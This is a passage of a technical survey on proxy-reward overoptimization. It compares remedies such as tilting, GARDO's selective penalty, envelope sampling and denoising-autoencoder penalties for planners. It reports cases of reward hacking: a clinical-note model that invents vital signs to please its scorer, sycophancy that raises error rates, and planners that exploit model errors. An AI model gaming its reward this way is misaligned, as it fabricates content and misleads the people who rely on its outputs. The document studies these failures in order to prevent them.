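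A second test used trained reward models as proxies for the true reward. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies had 44 million. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and stopping at the right n or choosing the right temperature kept the peak value. In others the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, so the best policy was the original model.

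Hedging deliberately gives up some proxy reward, and it also requires true-reward labels. The second test had gold scores for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in total. Far fewer labels can be enough to set one parameter, but the peak in true reward moves if the prompts or the proxy change. Hedging also cannot raise the true reward above the best point on the existing curve, because it does not correct the proxy's errors.

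### Changing the tempering and the tilt

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second parameter to the exponential tilt:

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^α exp(βR(x, y)),

where β is 1/η. Raising α above 1 makes the reference model's preferences sharper, and α = 0 ignores them. The entropy limit that Walker and colleagues added to REPS also changes this exponent, but only downwards.

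They also allow β to be negative, which lowers the probability of answers that the proxy scores highly. This can help when the proxy is wrong more often than right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the proxy gives a score of 1 to one and 0 to the other. If the proxy gives the 1 to the correct answer with probability c, independently of the reference model, and the reference model's probabilities are accurate, then by Bayes' rule the best β is log(c/(1 − c)). This is 1.39 when c is 0.8, zero when c is 0.5, and −1.39 when c is 0.2.

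Wang and colleagues fitted α and β using 200 questions with known answers. Their first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some with images. The reference model answered 63.4% correctly when they sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. They paired it with artificial proxies that picked wrong answers at a set rate. Following a proxy alone gives exactly the proxy's accuracy, so a bad proxy greatly lowers accuracy.

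The fitted combination generally did better than either the proxy or the reference model alone. When the proxy was accurate, α fell close to zero, so the correction lost little of the proxy's benefit. When the proxy was inaccurate and β was restricted to positive values, accuracy fell back towards that of the reference model. Below about 40% proxy accuracy, a negative β did better than a positive one. However, a real reward model may fail on particular kinds of question, and no single pair of weights can correct that.

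In the second test, four small language models judged one another's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and each model's score for a solution was its average log-probability per token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over different numbers of candidates:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Single sample | Strongest best-of-n rule | Fitted weights, random choice | Fitted weights, top choice |
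|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Fitting the weights raised accuracy by up to 3.4 points over the strongest best-of-n rule, but lowered it slightly when Phi-3.5-mini wrote the solutions. A single sample from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than any combination in the other three rows. When Gemma wrote the solutions, the fitted weight on Phi-3.5-mini's score was more than three times any other weight. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from using a stronger model's scores.

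### Checking the proxy against other models

Combining several scorers helps most when they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues work this out for m equally good scorers. Suppose each scorer's evidence for the right answer over a wrong one is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so a single scorer is right 84% of the time. If every pair of scorers has correlation c, the sum of their scores picks the right answer with probability

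Φ(√(m/(1 + c(m − 1)))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Four independent scorers are right 97.7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, four scorers reach only 89.7%, and even an unlimited number cannot exceed 92.1%.

Reward models trained on similar data are likely to have correlated errors. This matters for the selective KL penalty in *GARDO*, which relies on disagreement between a proxy reward model and two others. He and colleagues measure this disagreement for each image by taking the share of the batch it beats under the proxy and subtracting its average share under the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch under the proxy but 50% and 40% under the others scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50.

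When the proxy reward was the legibility of rendered text, standard training produced readable text in noisy, unrealistic images with blurred backgrounds. He and colleagues found that penalising the most suspicious tenth or so of each batch was enough to prevent this. Penalising every image also discourages exploitation, but slows learning on images that the proxy scores correctly.

They illustrate this drawback with a small model trained on a mixture of Gaussians, where several separate regions have high reward. A strong penalty on all samples stopped the reward from rising, while a weak one let the model collapse onto a few regions. The full method found every region and reached the maximum reward. However, it also includes a bonus for diverse samples, and that bonus alone was enough to find the separate regions, so the experiment does not show how much the selective penalty contributes.

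### Envelope sampling

The remedies so far limit the use of a flawed proxy. Another is to correct it with a small number of true labels before optimising it. The choice of outputs to label matters because typical outputs of the original model provide little information about the rare ones that the proxy overrates.

Dandapanthula and colleagues quantify this problem. Let h be the true reward and r the corrected proxy, and let ρ be the distribution from which the designer draws outputs to label. After an exact tilt at temperature η, the loss compared with tilting on the true reward, measured by the KL-penalised objective, is at most

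(C/2η) · Var_ρ(r − h).

The variance measures the remaining error on the kind of output the designer labelled. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio, over all mixtures of the two rewards, of an output's probability after optimisation to its probability under ρ. If the designer labels samples from the original model, and optimisation could raise an output's probability from one in a thousand to one in two, then C is at least 500.

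Their method, envelope sampling, chooses ρ to minimize the worst-case C. It starts from the model that the uncorrected proxy would produce and considers every correction of the proxy up to a given size. For each output, it takes the highest probability under any of these corrections, then scales these probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the model optimised on the proxy gives two outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a correction can change the difference between their rewards by up to 3η. The less likely output could then reach a probability of 0.69, and the other 0.99. After scaling these maximums to sum to 1, the method labels the less likely output 41% of the time and the other 59%. It therefore mostly labels outputs that optimisation would favour, but labels the unlikely ones among them more often than the model would produce them.

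The main experiment used a small language model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A second model, the proxy, scored the notes for completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes, had a stronger model rewrite the proxy's scoring instructions in the light of those labels, and then trained the note-writer against the revised proxy. After 128 training updates, averaged over three runs, the results were:

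| | Before training | Labels on the original model's notes | Labels from envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Reference quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Both versions raised the original completeness score. With envelope sampling, this no longer reduced accuracy, but quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model, so the main benefit was avoiding damage. The reference scores also came from a language model, because physician review was unavailable at this scale. That model is from the same family as the one that rewrote the instructions, so both may miss the same problems.

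The sycophancy experiment described earlier gives a cleaner comparison. Tilting on the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, because about 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 labels on answers sampled from the envelope, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling both answers to every question took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

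Envelope sampling requires an extra round of work before the final training. In the clinical experiment, the designer first had to train a model on the flawed proxy and then draw notes from it to label. Labelling that model's typical outputs would skip the reweighting, which Dandapanthula and colleagues found necessary when the proxy overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts. Without reweighting, the most overrated kind presumably crowds out the others.

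### Planners that exploit a learned dynamics model

A planner with a perfect reward function can still choose a bad plan because it relies on wrong predictions from its model. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for an input that makes a neural network give a desired wrong output.

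The problem appeared in an experiment on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. A neural network learned the reactor's dynamics from data recorded under an ordinary controller. The planner used gradients to find valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The plan worked in the network's predictions, but in the simulated reactor the measurements moved far from those predictions and the pressure exceeded its safety limit of 300 kilopascals.

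Their remedy is a penalty on unfamiliar trajectories. A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to remove added noise from examples, here short stretches x of recorded states and actions. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the ideal denoiser is

g(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x),

where p is the density of the noisy data. It moves each input towards more common data, and usually moves unfamiliar inputs further. The planner therefore subtracts a multiple of ‖g(x) − x‖² from the predicted return. For data from a standard Gaussian and σ = 0.5, the ideal denoiser is g(x) = 0.8x, so the penalty before scaling is 0.04 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 5.

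A planner might exploit the denoiser instead. Boney and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the denoiser represents the gradient of the log density directly, but they offer no proof.

The size of the problem depended on the task and on the optimiser. For a cart balancing a pole, which has a single control, the learned model was accurate after a few episodes and neither CEM nor a gradient optimiser exploited it. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with more joints to control, the gradient optimiser and, to a lesser extent, CEM found plans with predicted rewards far above the real ones. This fits how CEM works, since it can only move towards sequences it has already sampled, while a gradient can lead directly to a narrow error between samples.

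Boney and colleagues then ran the half-cheetah with replanning at every step. They used the ensemble models of PETS, trained for 300 episodes, and averaged five test episodes for each of three separately trained ensembles:

| Optimiser | Real return without penalty | Real return with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Gradient (Adam) | failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

The penalty raised CEM's average real return by 18%, even though PETS already uses several networks to guard against model errors. But the difference is smaller than the spread of returns either with or without the penalty, and the results come from only three trained ensembles. The evidence that the penalty helps is stronger for the gradient optimiser, because without the penalty its actions made the simulator unstable.

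The problem can persist with replanning, because a warm start continues the search from the previous plan and so gives the planner more updates in which to find errors in the model. During training, the penalty also discourages visits to unfamiliar states, where new data would improve the model most.

### CEM and MPPI on one learned model

Okada and Taniguchi compared CEM with MPPI in the same test where they compared averaging the returns with averaging the weights. Both planners ran on the half-cheetah with the same learned dynamics model, made of several networks.

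Suppose all five networks predict a return of 5 for plan A, while four predict 2 for plan B and the fifth predicts 10. B's average is 3.6, and its one high prediction may well be an error. At η = 2, averaging the exponential weights gives A a weight of 12.2 and B 31.9. Exponentiating the average return instead leaves A at 12.2 and gives B 6.0.

With CEM and a threshold of 4.5, averaging the weights gives 1 to A and 0.2 to B, so A is still preferred. With a threshold of 6, A's weight falls to 0 and B's stays at 0.2, so CEM can favour the doubtful plan too. But a single prediction never contributes more than 0.2, however high it is.

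Over ten runs, the real returns were:

| Planner | Weights averaged | Returns averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 5,603 ± 541 | 11,843 ± 296 |
| MPPI | 2,789 ± 648 | 9,765 ± 231 |

Averaging the weights reduced CEM's return by 53% and MPPI's by 71%. MPPI's larger loss is consistent with the example, since exponential weights have no upper limit. However, this is weak evidence for a general ranking, because the test covered one task and did not match the KL divergence of the two planners' updates. In the main experiments, where both planners averaged returns before computing weights, MPPI did better than CEM on a four-legged robot but not on the other tasks.

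The remedy adds little computation if the planner already simulates each plan several times, as PETS does, but it works only if the networks' predictions for the plan differ. Okada and Taniguchi found that separately trained networks gave much better results than dropout, which takes less computation and estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network.

### Indirect evidence about REPS, MPO, MPPI and CEM

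None of these experiments runs REPS, MPO, MPPI and CEM on the same flawed reward, so they don't show how the four algorithms rank. The closest comparison, between CEM and MPPI, had a correct reward and errors in the dynamics.

The work on best-of-n and tilting compares selection with exponential weighting in isolation, but it applies each rule only once, to a fixed pool of answers. REPS and MPO repeat the update with new samples, so they can reach outputs that are missing from a fixed pool. In the clinical-note experiment, training raised the frequency of a rare error from 1.6% to 19.8% of notes. However, the experiment used direct preference optimization, which has the same ideal solution as an exponential tilt but fits the policy differently.

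The most relevant evidence for MPO comes from tests of its M-step limit. Removing the limit considerably lowered performance with a learned Q-function. The policy may have exploited errors in Q, or the fitting may have been unstable. PMPO, a later variant, did exploit a reward model, but unlike standard MPO, it also learned from rejected samples.

In the half-cheetah experiments, with the same learned model, a search that reweighted samples exploited errors less than one that followed gradients. This suggests that a policy that imitates weighted actions may also exploit errors less than one that follows the gradient of a learned Q-function, as DDPG does. The comparison by Park and colleagues does not settle this, because they tuned the strength of imitation using the intended reward.

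A direct test would need a proxy with known errors, and each algorithm would need the same starting distribution and number of samples. Matching the algorithms by total KL divergence alone would not be enough, because Gao and colleagues found that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the true score. Comparing true returns at equal proxy returns would show more directly how much of each algorithm's apparent gain is real.
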